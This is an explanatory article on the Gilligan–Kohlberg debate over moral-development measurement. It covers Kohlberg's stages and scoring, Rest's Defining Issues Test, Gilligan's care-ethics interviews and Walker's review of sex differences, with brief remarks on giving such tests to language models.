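# The Gilligan–Kohlberg debate and moral-development tests applied to language models

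## Kohlberg's stages and the tests built on them, 1958–1979

The Gilligan–Kohlberg debate is a dispute in psychology and moral philosophy about what mature moral reasoning is and how to measure it. Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987), an American psychologist, ranked moral reasoning in six stages, with principles of justice at the top. Carol Gilligan, who worked with him at Harvard, argued that his scale undervalued reasoning about care and responsibility, which she had first heard in interviews with women. Her book *In a Different Voice* (1982) prompted so much research that the philosopher Alison Jaggar called it "a minor academic industry" (recounted in Larrabee, *An Ethic of Care*, 1993). Since 2023, researchers have given tests derived from Kohlberg's stages to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the results with human scores.

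The debate involves three questions that have to be answered separately. Do women score lower than men on Kohlberg's tests? Do women and men differ in moral orientation, that is, in whether they see a moral problem in terms of rights and fairness (justice) or needs and relationships (care)? And do the tests leave out care reasoning, regardless of who takes them? All three depend on what the tests measure, and the tests originated in Kohlberg's 1958 dissertation.

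### A theory of stages, after Piaget

Kohlberg wrote that dissertation, on the moral choices of adolescent boys, at the University of Chicago. He took his framework from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had described children's thinking as a series of stages. In Piaget's account, older children not only know more facts but can carry out mental operations that younger children cannot, and each new set of operations reorganises how they think about everything. Piaget had also studied children's ideas about rules and fairness. Kohlberg extended this work through adolescence into adulthood, and Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, describes the resulting theory as going well beyond Piaget's first version.

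Kohlberg kept Piaget's idea that a stage is a general way of reasoning, so a person should reason in much the same form about different problems. He also kept the idea that people construct their stages by trying to make sense of their own social experience, and do not simply absorb them from parents or teachers. Kohlberg looked for a moral counterpart to Piaget's logical operations as well. He called these "justice operations", the mental steps by which a person balances conflicting claims, for instance by asking whether a decision would still look fair if the people involved changed places.

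He also made two stronger claims. The first was that everyone who develops moves through the stages in a fixed order, without skipping any or sliding back. The second was that each stage is more adequate than the one before it, philosophically as well as psychologically. A person at a later stage can settle conflicts she could not settle before, and can take more people's claims into account while doing so. Kohlberg knew the second claim would provoke philosophers, many of whom hold that nobody can derive what people ought to think from facts about how they do think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, he called his first monograph on ethics *From Is to Ought*, with a subtitle about committing this "naturalistic fallacy" and getting away with it. Critics objected that he had presented one school of moral philosophy, the tradition of Immanuel Kant and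 John Rawls, as the natural end point of human development.

The evidence that the stages come in a fixed order is mixed, though it is better than the evidence that later stages are philosophically superior, which no experiment could supply. Kohlberg and his colleagues reinterviewed the same boys every three or four years for about two decades. Their 1983 report is the main support for the staircase model, in which a person moves up one stage at a time. James Rest, the American psychologist who designed the field's best-known questionnaire, accepted that the stages form a developmental sequence but doubted the staircase model. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) preferred a model of shifting proportions, in which a person uses several ways of thinking at once and the more advanced ones gradually replace the others.

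Other researchers tested the hierarchy without a twenty-year study. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of the different stages by moral sophistication. The students' rankings supported Kohlberg's order. This is good evidence that people recognise the ranking, but it cannot show that anyone went through the stages in that order. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, used Rest's questionnaire with 234 people in three age groups. They found no clear ordering of specific stages, and so failed to replicate a positive result from 1978.

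Kohlberg's original work used only males, as Dunkel, Gladden and Mathes (2016) point out in *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning*, and Gilligan later built part of her case on this. Kohlberg offered his stages as universal. A sequence found in boys may well hold for girls too, but a study of boys alone cannot establish that.

### Six stages, one dilemma

Kohlberg presented people with short stories in which two moral claims conflict, and asked what the main character should do and why. In the most famous story, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying, and her doctors know of one drug that would save her, a form of radium discovered by a druggist in the same town. The druggist paid $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz borrows from everyone he knows and raises about half the price. He asks the druggist to sell it for less or let him pay later, but the druggist refuses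 because he discovered the drug and means to make money from it. Heinz then breaks into the laboratory and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done that.

Kohlberg assigned stages by the reasons people gave for their answers and had little interest in whether they answered "yes" or "no". The table gives a typical concern for each stage and an invented reason for each answer.

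| Stage | What carries weight | Heinz should steal the drug | Heinz should not steal the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment and obedience | The radium only cost $200, so he won't get into much trouble. | The police will catch him and put him in prison. |
| 2 | One's own interests, and fair exchange | He wants his wife back, and a short sentence is a price worth paying. | Years in prison would cost him more than he gains. |
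| 3 | The expectations of people close to one | A good husband would do this for his wife. | He has done all that a decent man can do, and nobody will think him heartless. |
| 4 | Law, duty and social order | He took on a duty to his wife when he married. He should then pay the druggist and accept his punishment. | If everyone broke the law when they were desperate, there would soon be no law. |
| 5 | Rights, and rules that people could agree on | Property law exists to serve people, and it has failed if it lets a woman die for a profit. | The druggist has a right to payment under rules that protect everyone, and the way to fix a bad rule is to change it. |
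| 6 | Universal ethical principles | Anyone who might turn out to be the dying woman would put life above property. | Other patients may need that dose just as badly, and their lives count equally. |

Kohlberg grouped the stages in pairs. At Stages 1 and 2, the pre-conventional level, a person considers only the consequences for particular individuals, usually herself. At Stages 3 and 4, the conventional level, she reasons from what her family or community expects of her or what the law requires. At Stages 5 and 6, the post-conventional level, she reasons from principles she can use to judge the law. Some researchers divide Stage 5 into 5A, where obligation comes from people's voluntary commitment to cooperate, and 5B, where it comes from fair procedures for choosing laws that serve the general welfare.

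The choice in the third column is the same in all six rows. Knowing only that someone would steal the drug therefore doesn't tell a psychologist that person's stage, and two people who disagree about what Heinz should do may both be reasoning at Stage 4. Kohlberg described this as a difference between the content of a judgment and its structure. The two are harder to separate at Stage 6, because Kohlberg argued that reasoning at that stage, if carried through, favours saving the woman, so the structure begins to determine the choice.

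In the table, concern for a spouse, for loyalty and for being a good person in the eyes of loved ones appears at Stage 3, below concern for law and well below concern for rights. This placement matters a great deal for what came later. A respondent who thinks about Heinz mainly as a husband with a sick wife risks a middling score unless she also brings in rules or principles.

### The Moral Judgment Interview

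Kohlberg's own instrument was the Moral Judgment Interview. An interviewer presents three dilemmas and asks standard questions after each to draw out the person's reasons. For example, the interviewer asks whether it would make a difference if Heinz did not love his wife or if the dying person were a stranger, and whether people should do everything they can to obey the law.

A trained scorer then works through the transcript. Kohlberg, Anne Colby and their colleagues set out the current method in a two-volume manual in 1987. The scorer first sorts the person's reasons by the value they support; in Heinz's case the two main values are life and law. She then compares each reason with the manual's model judgments, each assigned to a stage, and records a match only if the underlying form of the argument is the same. She uses the matches to work out what share of the person's reasoning falls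 at each stage.

The scorer can report the result as a stage, or as a mixture of two neighbouring stages, but researchers who want to compare groups usually need a single number. For this they use the moral maturity score, which is the sum of each stage number multiplied by the percentage of reasoning at that stage. A person who reasons 60% at Stage 3 and 40% at Stage 4 receives

(3 × 60) + (4 × 40) = 340.

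Pure Stage 1 reasoning gives 100 and pure Stage 5 reasoning gives 500. Because the score is an average, different mixtures of stages can produce the same number. Someone who reasoned 80% at Stage 3 and 20% at Stage 5 would also receive 340, although Kohlberg's theory rules out skipping Stage 4.

The scale stops at 500 because Kohlberg and his colleagues removed Stage 6 from the scoring after finding that none of the boys they followed into adulthood reasoned at that stage by the standards of the revised manual. Kohlberg kept Stage 6 as the theoretical end point of development. This is awkward because he had defined the whole sequence from the viewpoint of its highest stages. If nobody in the study reached Stage 6, the claim that everyone develops towards it depends heavily on philosophy. Stage 5 was also rare. Rest and colleagues call the rarity of post-conventional scores, in the United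 States and elsewhere, one of the most serious problems with Kohlberg's research.

Kohlberg also revised the scoring through the 1970s and 1980s, largely to separate structure from content, so that a scorer would credit the form of a person's argument and ignore the particular institutions or values she mentioned. As a result, a Stage 4 score in an early study may not mean the same thing as a Stage 4 score in a later one.

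### The Defining Issues Test

Interviews and scorer training take time. In the early 1970s Rest began work on the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a questionnaire that a whole classroom could fill in at once and a machine could score. He published his main account of it in 1979. The original version has six stories, about whether Heinz should steal the drug, a principal should stop a controversial student newspaper, students should occupy a university building in protest against the Vietnam War, an employer should hire a minority applicant in a prejudiced town, a neighbour should report an escaped prisoner who has lived an exemplary life for years, and a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller. A short form uses three of them.

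The respondent reads a story and chooses an action, or ticks "can't decide". She then reads 12 considerations about the case and rates each on a five-point scale from "great" to "no" importance. Finally, she ranks the four most important. Most of the considerations correspond to one of Kohlberg's stages. Many are questions, and none is a full argument for or against the action. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) explain that they kept the items fragmentary so that a respondent has to fill in the rest of the argument from her own understanding. An item that means little to her should receive a low rating.

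Two kinds of item don't represent any stage. The "A" (anti-establishment) items express a general contempt for tradition and the existing order, and researchers usually disregard the score they give. The "M" items are meaningless sentences that Rest included to catch people who answer carelessly or choose whatever sounds impressive. If a respondent ranks too many of them highly, the scorer discards her questionnaire.

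The main result is the P score, where P stands for "principled". It uses only the four rankings. If the item in first place is a Stage 5 or Stage 6 consideration, it earns 4 points; the second place is worth 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. Any other item earns nothing. For a single story the scorer multiplies the total by 10, so the score runs from 0 to 100. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, give a convenient example. A respondent ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9, in that order, and of these only items 12 and 3 are post-conventional. The first and third places count, and the score is

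10 × (4 + 2) = 60.

The score for the whole test is the average across the stories. The same calculation, using only the items for one stage, gives a score for that stage.

A P score of 60 means that post-conventional considerations received 60% of the weight in a person's rankings, not that the person is "at Stage 5". The other 40% may have gone to law and order, personal ties or nonsense items. People who answer at random also score above zero on average. If three of the 12 considerations in a story are post-conventional, each of the four ranked places has a one-in-four chance of going to one of them, so random ranking gives an average score of 25. With four such considerations, the average rises to about 33. A score in the twenties can therefore come from a person who steadily prefers lower-stage reasons or from one who has not understood the task, and one has to look at the M items and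 the other stage scores to tell which.

### What people score

Average P scores rise with schooling. In Rest's American norms, junior high school students average about 22, senior high school students about 32 and college students about 42. Law and medical students score around 50, and doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science about 65. The adult average is near 40, slightly below that of college students, which suggests that education matters more than age among adults. Rest and colleagues report that level of education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance in DIT scores in large mixed samples, from junior high school to the doctorate. They also cite a review of a dozen studies that followed 755 students through liberal arts colleges and found that scores rose by 0.80 of a standard deviation between the first year and the last, a large gain compared with other psychological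 measures in college students.

This pattern has at least two explanations. Education may improve people's moral judgment by widening their view of society, as Rest believed. Or college may teach people which considerations educated people treat as important. The high score of doctoral students in moral philosophy fits both explanations, since the post-conventional items use ideas these students work with every day. Rest's group answered the crudest version of the second explanation by pointing out that DIT scores predict outcomes that interested them, including professional decisions and many kinds of helpful behaviour, even after controlling for verbal ability and general intelligence. Most of those links are modest, though. In one review, 32 of 47 measures of behaviour showed a statistically significant relation to DIT scores.

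DIT scores typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes, with liberals scoring higher, and some critics have argued that Kohlberg's theory is political ideology presented as cognitive development. Rest's group replied that the scores carry information beyond political attitude, and that a thinker can be post-conventional and conservative, or conventional and left-wing. The reply is fair but incomplete, because respondents who favour post-conventional items also tend to support abortion rights and gay rights, and those who favour Stage 4 items tend not to. The test separates reasons from conclusions less thoroughly than the Heinz table suggests.

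By the end of the 1990s Rest's group had replaced stages with three broader "schemas", or patterns of thought. The postconventional schema combines Stages 5 and 6, and the maintaining norms schema corresponds to Stage 4. The personal interest schema combines Stages 2 and 3 because items from those stages cluster together as a single factor in DIT data, so a selfish consideration and concern for someone the character loves now count towards the same, least developed category. Rest and colleagues defended the arrangement by limiting what the test is for. They distinguished macromorality, which concerns the laws, institutions and roles of a society, from micromorality, which concerns face-to-face relations, where people admire loyalty and "partisan caring". Kohlberg's theory, they wrote, is more useful for macromorality, and much of the dissatisfaction with it came from people who cared about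 micromorality. This limit is easy to overlook when a P score is published as a measure of "moral development" in general.

### Two later questionnaires

Rest and his colleagues introduced a revised test, the DIT-2, in 1999. It measures the same thing as the original but has clearer instructions, a better check for careless answers, and fewer stories, all of them new, so the Heinz dilemma is gone. They also devised an index, N2, to replace the P score. Like the P score, N2 reflects how highly a respondent ranks post-conventional items, but it also reflects how sharply her ratings separate those items from personal interest items. Two people with identical P scores can differ on N2 if one rated the personal interest items as having almost no importance and the other rated everything as important.

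In the 1970s, the German psychologist Georg Lind built a different kind of test, first called the Moral Judgment Test and later the Moral Competence Test. Respondents state their view on a dilemma and then rate a series of arguments, half for that view and half against it, with each stage represented on both sides. Lind wanted to know whether respondents judge the arguments by moral quality or by agreement with their own view. Someone who approves of a Stage 5 argument for their own position but dismisses one for the opposing position would score low, even if they favor principled reasoning. According to Tanmay and colleagues, Lind's test measures how consistently a person applies the same moral value, not the stage they have reached. Moral Competence scores and P scores are therefore not interchangeable, even though both tests draw on Kohlberg's stages.

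### Producing reasons and recognising them

The interview and the questionnaires differ most in what the respondent has to do. In the interview she must produce her own reasons and explain them to a stranger. On the DIT she only has to recognise which of somebody else's reasons seem important. Kohlberg, who called the scoring of interviews "relatively error-free", was never quite comfortable with this. He teased users of the DIT that it reminded him of alchemy, because they hoped to get gold from mere ratings and rankings, and he doubted its theoretical value until he died.

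Rest's group thought that Kohlberg trusted interviews too much. They argued that people can report their conclusions, but that psychologists have repeatedly found them poor at reporting the mental steps that led there. An expert, for example, may solve a problem and be unable to say how. Rest's group also said that in the published interviews, Kohlberg's participants sounded like John Rawls and Gilligan's sounded like feminists. If so, some of what a reader takes for the respondent's voice may come from the interviewer's questions or the researcher's choice of quotations. The criticism applies to Gilligan as well as Kohlberg, since she also worked from interviews.

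Recognizing an idea is also easier than producing one. Rest and his colleagues offered this as one reason why post-conventional thinking appears far more often on the DIT than in Kohlberg's interviews, where people get credit only for ideas they can put into words and defend. That is a fault in the interview if the aim is to find out what people understand. The DIT has the opposite weakness, because respondents may get credit for ideas they recognize but would never have thought of. The M items guard against this only in part, since they identify people who fall for empty phrases but not people who have learned which phrases are respectable. Scores on the two instruments correlate, but a high P score does not show that the respondent would come up with a Stage 5 reason for the Heinz dilemma unprompted. This matters even more when the respondent is a language model trained on a vast amount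 of other people's moral argument.

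## Gilligan's critique, 1977–1982

Gilligan helped produce one of the findings she later disputed. In 1971 she, Kohlberg and two colleagues reported a study of high school students in which most of the girls' answers were scored at Stage 3 and more of the boys' at Stage 4. A few years later she wrote a paper arguing that results like this might reflect the scale more than the girls. In NYU Skirball's *Disrupting the Story* (2026), she recalls that she wrote it for herself, sure that no one was interested, and that her students passed mimeographed copies to their friends. The *Harvard Educational Review* published it in 1977 as *In a Different Voice*, a title she used again for her 1982 book.

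### The argument about the scale

Gilligan began the article, *In a Different Voice* (reprinted in 1985), with the view of adulthood she found in developmental psychology. Piaget, Kohlberg and the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson all saw growing up as separating from other people and learning to think independently of one's circumstances. They had based this view largely on men's lives. It fitted women badly, and psychologists had mostly concluded that something was wrong with women's development.

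Gilligan found several examples in the psychological literature. Sigmund Freud wrote in 1925 that women show less sense of justice than men and more often let affection or hostility sway their judgments. Piaget, who watched children at play, reported in 1932 that girls cared less than boys about codifying the rules and were more willing to change them. In 1969 Kohlberg and his colleague Richard Kramer described Stage 3 as the typical stage for women, and as adequate for the personal conflicts in their lives. Elliot Turiel found in 1973 that girls reached Stage 3 sooner than boys but tended to stay there while the boys moved on.

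Gilligan set these findings beside studies of sex stereotypes by Inge Broverman and her colleagues. People in those studies thought an adult needed qualities such as thinking for oneself and deciding clearly, but they associated these qualities with men and thought them undesirable in women. They wanted women to be tactful, gentle and aware of other people's feelings. Kohlberg defined Stage 3 as the stage at which a person identifies the good with what pleases or helps others and wins their approval. The traits most people considered good in a woman therefore marked her as less developed on his scale.

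Kohlberg thought women would move beyond Stage 3 once they had to solve problems beyond their personal relationships, and would then follow the same path as men. Gilligan asked why there should be only one path. She could point to two psychologists who had already wondered whether the scoring was biased. Norma Haan had studied the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley, and Constance Holstein had followed a group of adolescents and their parents for three years. Both found that women's moral judgments were more closely tied to empathy and compassion than men's. Their doubts centred on the step from Stage 3 to Stage 4, where concern for particular people gives way to concern for society. Gilligan argued that if psychologists build a scale from male answers, a woman who reasons differently can only appear less developed.

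This is a good reason to distrust the scale, but it doesn't show that the scale is wrong. Women's lower scores could reflect the narrower opportunities open to them, which is roughly what Kohlberg believed. To make her case, Gilligan needed an independent account of mature reasoning about care.

### The abortion-decision study

By 1973 Gilligan was an assistant professor at Harvard and wanted to study people making real moral decisions. As she recalled in a 2014 lecture, *Revisiting "In a Different Voice"*, she had started with Harvard students facing the Vietnam draft, all of them men. In 1973 President Nixon ended the draft, and the Supreme Court legalised abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. She turned instead to women in the first three months of pregnancy who were considering an abortion.

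Gilligan preferred to study real decisions, partly because Kohlberg's dilemmas include almost nothing about the characters' histories or circumstances. This helps isolate principles of justice, but the women she interviewed tended to ask for the missing details or supply them, and such answers don't score at high stages. She also thought that many women hesitated to state moral judgments because they were used to deferring to men. One 31-year-old graduate believed it would be right to steal a drug to save someone else, but found it hard to defend stealing one to save her own life. Gilligan therefore studied abortion, a decision that was a woman's own to make and that directly raised the question of who would be hurt.

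Clinics and counselling services in the Boston area referred 29 women to Gilligan. The women ranged in age from their teens to their thirties and were diverse in race and social class. Some came because they wanted help thinking the decision through, and others because a counsellor was worried about their repeated abortions. Of the 29, 21 chose abortion, four decided to have the baby, one miscarried and three remained undecided.

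Gilligan asked each woman how she had become pregnant and how she had been thinking about it. She then asked what alternatives the woman was considering, what the reasons were for and against each, who else was involved, and how the decision affected her view of herself. She also asked whether there was a right way to make the decision, for this woman or for anyone. In the second part of the interview, the women answered three of Kohlberg's standard dilemmas, so Gilligan could compare their reasoning about a real choice with their reasoning about Heinz.

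The women Gilligan interviewed repeatedly called it "selfish" to do what they themselves wanted, whether that was having the baby or having an abortion, and "good" to do what other people wanted. A woman called Nina said she was having an abortion because her boyfriend needed her to support him through law school, and she looked startled when Gilligan asked what she wanted herself. Gilligan recalled that after several exchanges like this, she began asking women why it was good to respond to other people's needs but selfish to respond to their own. Many of them told her it was a good question. It was also a leading question, and it may have helped some of them reach what Gilligan went on to describe as the most advanced reasoning, in which a woman stops treating her own needs as selfish.

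### Three levels of care reasoning

Gilligan arranged the women's answers into three levels with two transitions between them. The levels parallel Kohlberg's pre-conventional, conventional and post-conventional levels, but they differ in how a woman understands the relationship between her own needs and other people's. As with the Heinz dilemma, her level depends on the reasons she gives, not on what she decides.

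At the first level a woman thinks about her own survival. An 18-year-old who was asked what she thought when she found out she was pregnant said only that she didn't want it, because she wasn't ready and wanted to finish school. When asked whether there was a right decision, she said there wasn't, because she didn't want it. She did not yet distinguish what she ought to do from what she wanted.

Gilligan described the first transition as a move from selfishness to responsibility, in which what a woman wants begins to differ from what she thinks she should do. One 17-year-old was at first happy to be pregnant because she was lonely and liked the idea of looking after a baby. She came to see this as selfish and unrealistic, because a child would need her at home and she liked to go out. She still wanted the baby but thought she should have an abortion.

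At the second level, goodness means caring for others, if necessary at one's own expense. A 25-year-old ended a pregnancy she wanted to continue because her lover was married and she felt responsible for his wife and children. She said she had only one choice. Afterwards she blamed him for it, and the relationship she had tried to protect suffered. Gilligan thought this outcome showed the flaw in the reasoning, because the woman had considered everyone's needs except her own and had then held her lover responsible for her own decision.

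In the second transition, which Gilligan called a move from goodness to truth, a woman begins to ask whether her own needs may count too, and whether she is being honest about them. Janet, a 24-year-old Catholic nurse, became pregnant again soon after the birth of her first child. Her doctor had advised against a second pregnancy and her husband was out of work. She also did not feel ready to be tied down with two children, and didn't know if that was selfish. She believed that abortion was taking a life and refused to hide this from herself. By the end she was judging her decision more by whether it was honest than by how much she had sacrificed.

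At the third level, which Gilligan called a morality of nonviolence, the rule against hurting people becomes a general principle that protects the woman herself as well as everyone else. Another 25-year-old, facing a second abortion, had gone to the welfare office hoping that it would refuse her money and so settle the matter, but it did not refuse. She came to think that she had a responsibility to herself and decided on the abortion, which she still regarded as a very serious act. She also resolved to end a bad relationship in a way that would hurt the man as little as possible. When she considered the Heinz dilemma, she asked who would be hurt more, the druggist who lost some money or the person who lost her life.

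Not every woman moved forward through Gilligan's levels. A musician in her late twenties, let down by a lover who thought she should raise the child without his presence or money, fell back on what she called a fight for her own survival. Bill Puka, in Larrabee's anthology, points out that Gilligan never observed any one woman pass through all three levels. He suggests that the levels may be ways of coping with men's power over women rather than stages of development. A woman might protect herself, please the people she depends on, or look after her own interests where they let her. Gilligan's interviews can't rule this out, because she derived the levels from women in a single kind of crisis, many of whom risked losing a man's support.

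Kohlberg told Gilligan in 1976 that none of these women reasoned from principles when they answered his dilemmas, although several spoke about morality in general in terms he regarded as post-conventional. The interviews are compatible with both of the explanations that he and Gilligan gave for this gap. Kohlberg thought the women were moving from conventional to principled thinking, while Gilligan thought they already had a principle that his scoring did not account for.

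To show the contrast, Gilligan quoted a 25-year-old man from Kohlberg's long-term study, whom Kohlberg had placed at Stage 5 and possibly moving to Stage 6. He explained morality as respecting other people's rights and not interfering with them. She contrasted him with a woman in her late twenties who wondered whether she should buy shoes when other people had none, and who spoke of a drive to take care of her mother, of children and of the world. Two quotations are a weak basis for ranking two ways of reasoning, though it is hard to see why his answer is the more mature. Gilligan didn't want to reverse the ranking. She thought that people of both sexes mature by learning from the other view. In her account, women come to see that they have an equal claim to care, and men that leaving people alone isn't enough.

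### Jake and Amy

The best-known passage in the 1982 book, in the chapter *Images of Relationship* (1982, reprinted in 2005), compares two 11-year-olds' answers to the Heinz dilemma. Jake and Amy were in the same sixth-grade class and took part in a separate study of rights and responsibilities, for which Gilligan had chosen people of high intelligence, education and social class. Amy wanted to be a scientist and Jake preferred English to maths, so neither fitted the usual stereotypes. Gilligan wrote that she had picked a girl whose judgments the existing stages could not capture in order to draw attention to how psychologists interpret such answers.

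Jake is sure that Heinz should steal the drug, and he describes the dilemma as "sort of like a math problem with humans". He says a life is worth more than money, because the druggist can make his thousand dollars later from other patients but Heinz can't get his wife back. He thinks Heinz should steal the drug even if he doesn't love her. He also says that laws can contain mistakes and that a judge should give Heinz the lightest possible sentence.

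Amy doesn't think Heinz should steal the drug, but she doesn't think his wife should die either. She suggests that he could borrow the money. If he stole the drug, she says, he might go to jail, and then his wife might fall ill again with no one to get her more. She thinks he and the druggist should talk until they find another way, and that the druggist should give the wife the drug and let Heinz pay later. The interviewer keeps asking whether Heinz should steal it and why not. Amy's answers get shorter and less confident, until she says only that it's not right.

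On Kohlberg's scale, Jake's reasoning mixes Stages 3 and 4, and Amy's mixes Stages 2 and 3. If each child's answers were split evenly between the two stages, Jake's moral maturity score would be 350 and Amy's 250, a full stage apart.

Gilligan argued that Amy was answering a different question from the one the interviewer meant to ask. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should act, while Amy assumed he must help his wife and was considering whether stealing was the right thing to do. Jake saw a conflict between life and property, but Amy saw a druggist who had failed to respond to someone in need, and she looked for a solution that would keep all three people in touch. Her answers seemed evasive to an interviewer who expected an argument about rights.

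Gilligan's reading is persuasive about the interview but generous to Amy. In the dilemma, Heinz has already tried borrowing and asking to pay later. Amy proposes options that Kohlberg had ruled out to force a choice, so a scorer could fairly say that she had not faced the problem as set. A narrower version of Gilligan's point still holds. Someone who questions the terms of a dilemma may be thinking as hard as someone who accepts them, but under the scoring, children get credit only for the reasons they give for one side or the other.

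The children differed in the same way when Gilligan asked them how to choose between responsibility to oneself and responsibility to others. Jake proposed giving one-fourth to others and three-fourths to yourself. Amy said it depended on the situation, how close the other person was, and whether somebody else could help.

Gilligan's team interviewed both children again at 15. Her account of these interviews, in Larrabee's collection, may be better evidence than the original pair. Both children now raised both kinds of consideration about Heinz. Amy had learned to solve the problem in terms of justice and had risen a full stage. Jake had begun to consider the feelings and constraints of both Heinz and the druggist, but this did not raise his score on Kohlberg's measure. If Gilligan described the two changes accurately, the scale missed what Jake had learned, so boys could also lose credit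 for this kind of reasoning.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

By 1982, Gilligan had made three claims that readers have often treated as one: that there is a care orientation, that Kohlberg's scale undervalues it, and that it is found more often in women than in men. The second and third claims are independent. The scale could undervalue care even if men and women used it equally. Women could also use it more often without the scale being at fault, if reasoning from care were less mature.

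The interviews are most convincing as evidence that the care orientation exists. A few well-described cases can show that a way of reasoning exists, and the women's talk of hurt and responsibility sounds different from Jake's talk of priorities. It is harder to tell from quotations whether care differs in kind from justice or is concern for fairness applied to people one knows.

The claim that the scale undervalues care rests on the scores of Amy and of the women in the abortion study. It holds only if their reasoning was in fact mature, and the standard for maturity is Gilligan's own three levels, so anyone who rejects those levels can accept Kohlberg's scores. The claim does not depend on women scoring lower than men on average, and Gilligan told her critics that she had herself reported no sex difference on Kohlberg's measure in studies of 1979 and 1980.

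Supporting the claim about women and men requires evidence of how often each sex reasons from care, and the early work contains little. The book compares the sexes in another study, in which Gilligan and Susan Pollak analysed stories that 88 men and 50 women had written about a set of pictures. Some 51% of the men wrote at least one story containing violence, compared with 20% of the women. The men wrote violent stories most often about people in close relationships, and the women about people at work. When the picture showed two trapeze artists in mid-air, 22% of the women and 6% of the men added a safety net that wasn't in the picture. These differences are striking, but they concern what people imagine when they look at a picture, not how they reason about moral problems.

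Gilligan qualified this claim in places. She wrote in the book's introduction that the voice she describes "is characterized not by gender but theme". She called its association with women an empirical observation that was not absolute, and said that she had not chosen Amy "to exemplify sex differences per se". Yet other parts of the book gave readers some reason to take it as an account of how women think. The chapter on Jake and Amy adds two eight-year-olds, Jeffrey and Karen, and contrasts the structure of "the boys' thought" with that of the girls. The book's subtitle is *Psychological Theory and Women's Development*, and the chapters that set out the levels, "Concepts of Self and Morality" and "Crisis and Transition", draw on a study of women only.

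Gilligan chose the interview excerpts to illustrate her categories, and she did not publish a scoring method that someone else could have applied to the transcripts. The 1977 article doesn't show how many of the 29 women reasoned at each level. The women she quotes tend to be older at the higher levels, from 16 to 19 at the first and from 25 upwards at the third. This might reflect development, or it might reflect the different concerns of a schoolgirl and a married graduate student. Gilligan called the study cross-sectional, meaning that it compared different people at one time, but she didn't report a test of whether level rose with age. She also didn't report a longitudinal test, which would have followed the same women to see if they moved through the levels in order.

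Gilligan acknowledged much of this. She ends the 1977 article by saying that its design rules out generalisation, and that both the sequence of levels and the contrast between the sexes still needed testing. She also identified the most serious difficulty, which was that Kohlberg had studied males responding to invented conflicts over rights, while she had studied women making real decisions about pregnancy. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from their sex or from the problem they faced. It helped a little that she gave the women Kohlberg's invented dilemmas in the second half of her interviews, but no men took part in the abortion study. The draft study she gave up in 1973 would have included men facing a real decision.

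## The dispute over women's stage scores, 1984–1986

By the early 1980s, textbooks and the popular press were repeating the claim that women score lower than men on Kohlberg's scale, with most women stopping at Stage 3 while men go on to Stage 4. In the 1971 study of high school students by Gilligan, Kohlberg and two colleagues, which had helped start the argument, boys' and girls' average moral maturity scores were only 11 points apart, about a ninth of a stage. Lawrence Walker (1984) recorded this figure in *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning*, a review in *Child Development* that both sides later argued about.

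Walker reasoned that anyone who claims the scale is biased against women must at least show that men score higher on it. He set out to review every study that had used Kohlberg's interview and compared the sexes.

### What Walker counted

Walker left out studies that confounded age with sex (for example, by comparing mothers with their sons), chose participants for their stage, or reused data from an earlier report. When researchers had published the numbers of males and females at each stage without comparing them, he compared them himself.

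He also left out the DIT, which doesn't suit children or young adolescents, gives a continuous score instead of a stage, and defines the stages somewhat differently from Kohlberg. Rest had already reviewed the DIT studies in 1979 and found that they rarely showed a significant difference between the sexes.

| Age group | Studies | People | Samples | Reported differences | Differences that survived Walker's checks |
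|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood and early adolescence | 31 | 2,879 | 41 | 6 | 5, all favouring girls |
| Late adolescence and youth | 35 | 3,901 | 46 | 10 | 4 favouring males, 1 favouring women |
| Adulthood | 13 | 1,223 | 21 | 4 | 4, all favouring men |

The samples add up to 108, which some later papers give as the number of studies. One study could contribute several samples, such as one for each age group. The studies in the table add up to 79, but some appear in more than one row. Without the repeats, there are 61.

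For six of the 20 reported differences, the evidence did not show a simple difference between the sexes. In one study of children, the author claimed a difference that the reported statistics did not support. Three studies of young people lacked adequate statistics, and two more found that sex mattered only in combination with another factor. In one of those two, Levine's study of 300 undergraduates, women used more Stage 3 reasoning than men when the dilemma concerned fictitious characters, but not when it concerned the student's own mother or best friend.

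That leaves eight samples in which males scored higher and six in which females did. If the sexes did not differ, about five of 108 comparisons would reach statistical significance at the 5% level, so chance probably doesn't explain all 14. But the differences are small and go in both directions. In a Brazilian study, the girls averaged 275 and the boys 235, less than half a stage apart. In Israel, boys outscored girls among Muslim Arab students (296 to 249) and among disadvantaged immigrants (376 to 350), but not among Christian Arabs or students born on a kibbutz. Walker noted that women in the first two groups traditionally had low status and little education.

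He also combined the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. For each sample he took the probability of the observed result if the sexes did not differ and converted it to a standard score, Z, which is positive when males do better. He then added the scores and divided by the square root of the number of results, *k*:

Z (overall) = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₖ) / √k.

The result was +0.73, which was not statistically significant. If males and females reasoned equally well, a result at least this favourable to males would occur by chance 23% of the time.

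This test is weaker evidence than it looks. Many researchers had reported "no difference" without giving figures, and Walker entered a Z of zero for these results. A zero adds nothing to the sum but still increases *k*. For example, four results with a Z of 2 give an overall score of 8/√4 = 4, and adding 12 zeros cuts this to 8/√16 = 2. Walker thought the published record was biased in the other direction, because researchers who find no difference often don't mention it. No one could say which error was larger. The method also doesn't estimate the size of the difference between the sexes.

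### Education, work and the scoring manual

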